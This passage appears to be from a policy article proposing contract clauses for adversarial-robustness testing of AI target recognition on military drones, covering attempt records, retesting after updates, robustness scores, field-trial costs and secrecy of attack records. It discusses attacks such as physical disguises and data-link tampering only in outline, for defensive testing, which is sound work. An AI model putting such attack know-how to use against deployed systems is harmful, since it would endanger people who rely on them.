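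The images shouldn't only match what the drone will usually see. The AI-enabled systems guidebook warns that representative data may be counterproductive when success depends on rare events. A set that reflected a typical patrol might contain too few missile launchers to test whether the system recognises them.

#### 8. Require a record of every attempt

> The tester delivers a record of every case and every attempt, including failed and abandoned runs, and explains any departure from the test plan.

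If abandoned runs go unreported, a supplier could run five tests and report only the best. The cyber testing manual already requires testers to record departures from the plan and the reasons for them. Its list of reporting data includes the exact versions and configurations under test, the attackers' techniques and the evidence that an attack succeeded. A buyer can attach that list to the contract and add epsilon, the norm, the query count and the number of attempts.

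#### 9. Retest when the system or the threat changes

> The supplier reports every change to the model, the camera or the software that connects them. The tester reruns the digital attacks after each change and repeats the field trials after a change to the model's architecture or training data, or when the buyer identifies a new enemy technique.

The tested model should be the version that runs on the drone's own computer, since compressing or converting it for that hardware may change how it behaves. Manual 5000.101 includes an instruction for testers to consider this.

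The cyber testing manual lists new software releases, new components and new attack techniques among the changes whose risks testers must assess. Frequent updates will make this demanding. According to Courtney, a January 2026 memorandum from the Secretary of War makes vendors' ability to deliver the latest models within 30 days of public release a main buying criterion. Thirty days of adaptive attack would take up that whole period, so the clause should require a quick test for every update and a slower one for major changes.

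### Whether to keep the 8/255 figure at all

The buyer could keep the norm-bounded score only as a regression test, to check that an update hasn't broken something. The test runs automatically and needs no vehicle or test range. Comparing two versions on the same images also removes much of the sampling error. Suppose that, on a 1,000-image test, the new version fails on 40 images that the old one got right and gets 20 right that the old one failed on. The score falls by only two percentage points, which is within the usual three-point margin. But if the versions were equally good, the 60 changed images should split roughly evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 100 tests. The buyer would have good reason to ask what had changed.

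Others would require every bidder to meet a minimum score. That would screen out models that nobody has tried to harden, and it makes sense if an intruder might edit the stored video. For a system that will face only physical attacks, it could exclude the better weapon, because hardening can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A minimum score also gives suppliers a reason to use the tricks described above.

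A robustness score in a contract can be misread. Someone could copy "60% robust" into a briefing without the norm, the budget or the attack, and a commander could take it for a forecast. That is a reason to leave the score out, but suppliers could still put one in their brochures, where the buyer has no control over the test.

For most physical systems, the best choice is probably to require the digital test score after every update, with no pass mark, and to set the pass mark on mission failures in field trials. If the buyer's threat assessment includes an intruder in the data link, the digital test should also have a pass mark, at an epsilon that reflects what operators notice on their screens. In either case, the mission result should be the number in the summary.

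### What the fuller clause costs

The field trials cost the most. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds in at least 60% of passes, the tester needs 23 successes in 30 passes. Three disguises, two approach directions and two kinds of light make 12 combinations, and 30 passes for each makes 360. At 20 minutes per pass, that is 120 hours of flying for one version of the system. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems adds that repeated adversarial trials wear out equipment, so the tester may need extra drones.

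Pooling the passes is cheaper, because 232 successes in 360 would show an overall success rate of 60%. But a system could then fail all 30 passes in one of the 12 combinations and still qualify by succeeding in about 70% of the remaining passes. If the buyer can afford only a pooled test, it should at least reject any system that fails every pass in one combination.

Specialists may be scarcer than flying hours. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. That office doesn't run weapon tests, but programmes may well have similar trouble hiring people who can attack a neural network.

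GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, describes the department's January strategy as prioritising speed in AI development. Courtney quotes the Secretary's memorandum as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. A testing rule that exists only in a manual may therefore be easier to drop than one a supplier has signed, which is another reason to put the limits in the contract.

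A programme that can't afford all nine changes should prioritise the definition of failure, the access rights and the held-back images. These cost little apart from collecting the images, and they are hard to add after the contract is signed. A later buyer can still pay for a stronger attack if it has the model's weights and unseen images to run it on.

### What the clause gives away

An enemy who reads a published requirement can learn what the system is meant to withstand and exceed it, for example by using four square metres of paint against a drone that must cope with two. The buyer can publish the structure of the clause and put the areas, ranges, query limits and pass marks in a classified annex, as long as suppliers with clearance can read the annex before they bid, because they need those figures to design and price the system.

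The supplier doesn't need to see the test images or the independent team's planned attacks. The contract should state who may see each item, because secrecy from the supplier protects the test and secrecy from the enemy protects the weapon. DARPA's SABER programme will face the same questions about secrecy.

The record of every attempted attack is the most sensitive document. The buyer needs it to check the results and repeat the test, but it also contains working attacks on a weapon in service and the settings that produced them. The buyer should therefore own the record, store it apart from the summary report, and give the supplier only the cases needed for repairs.
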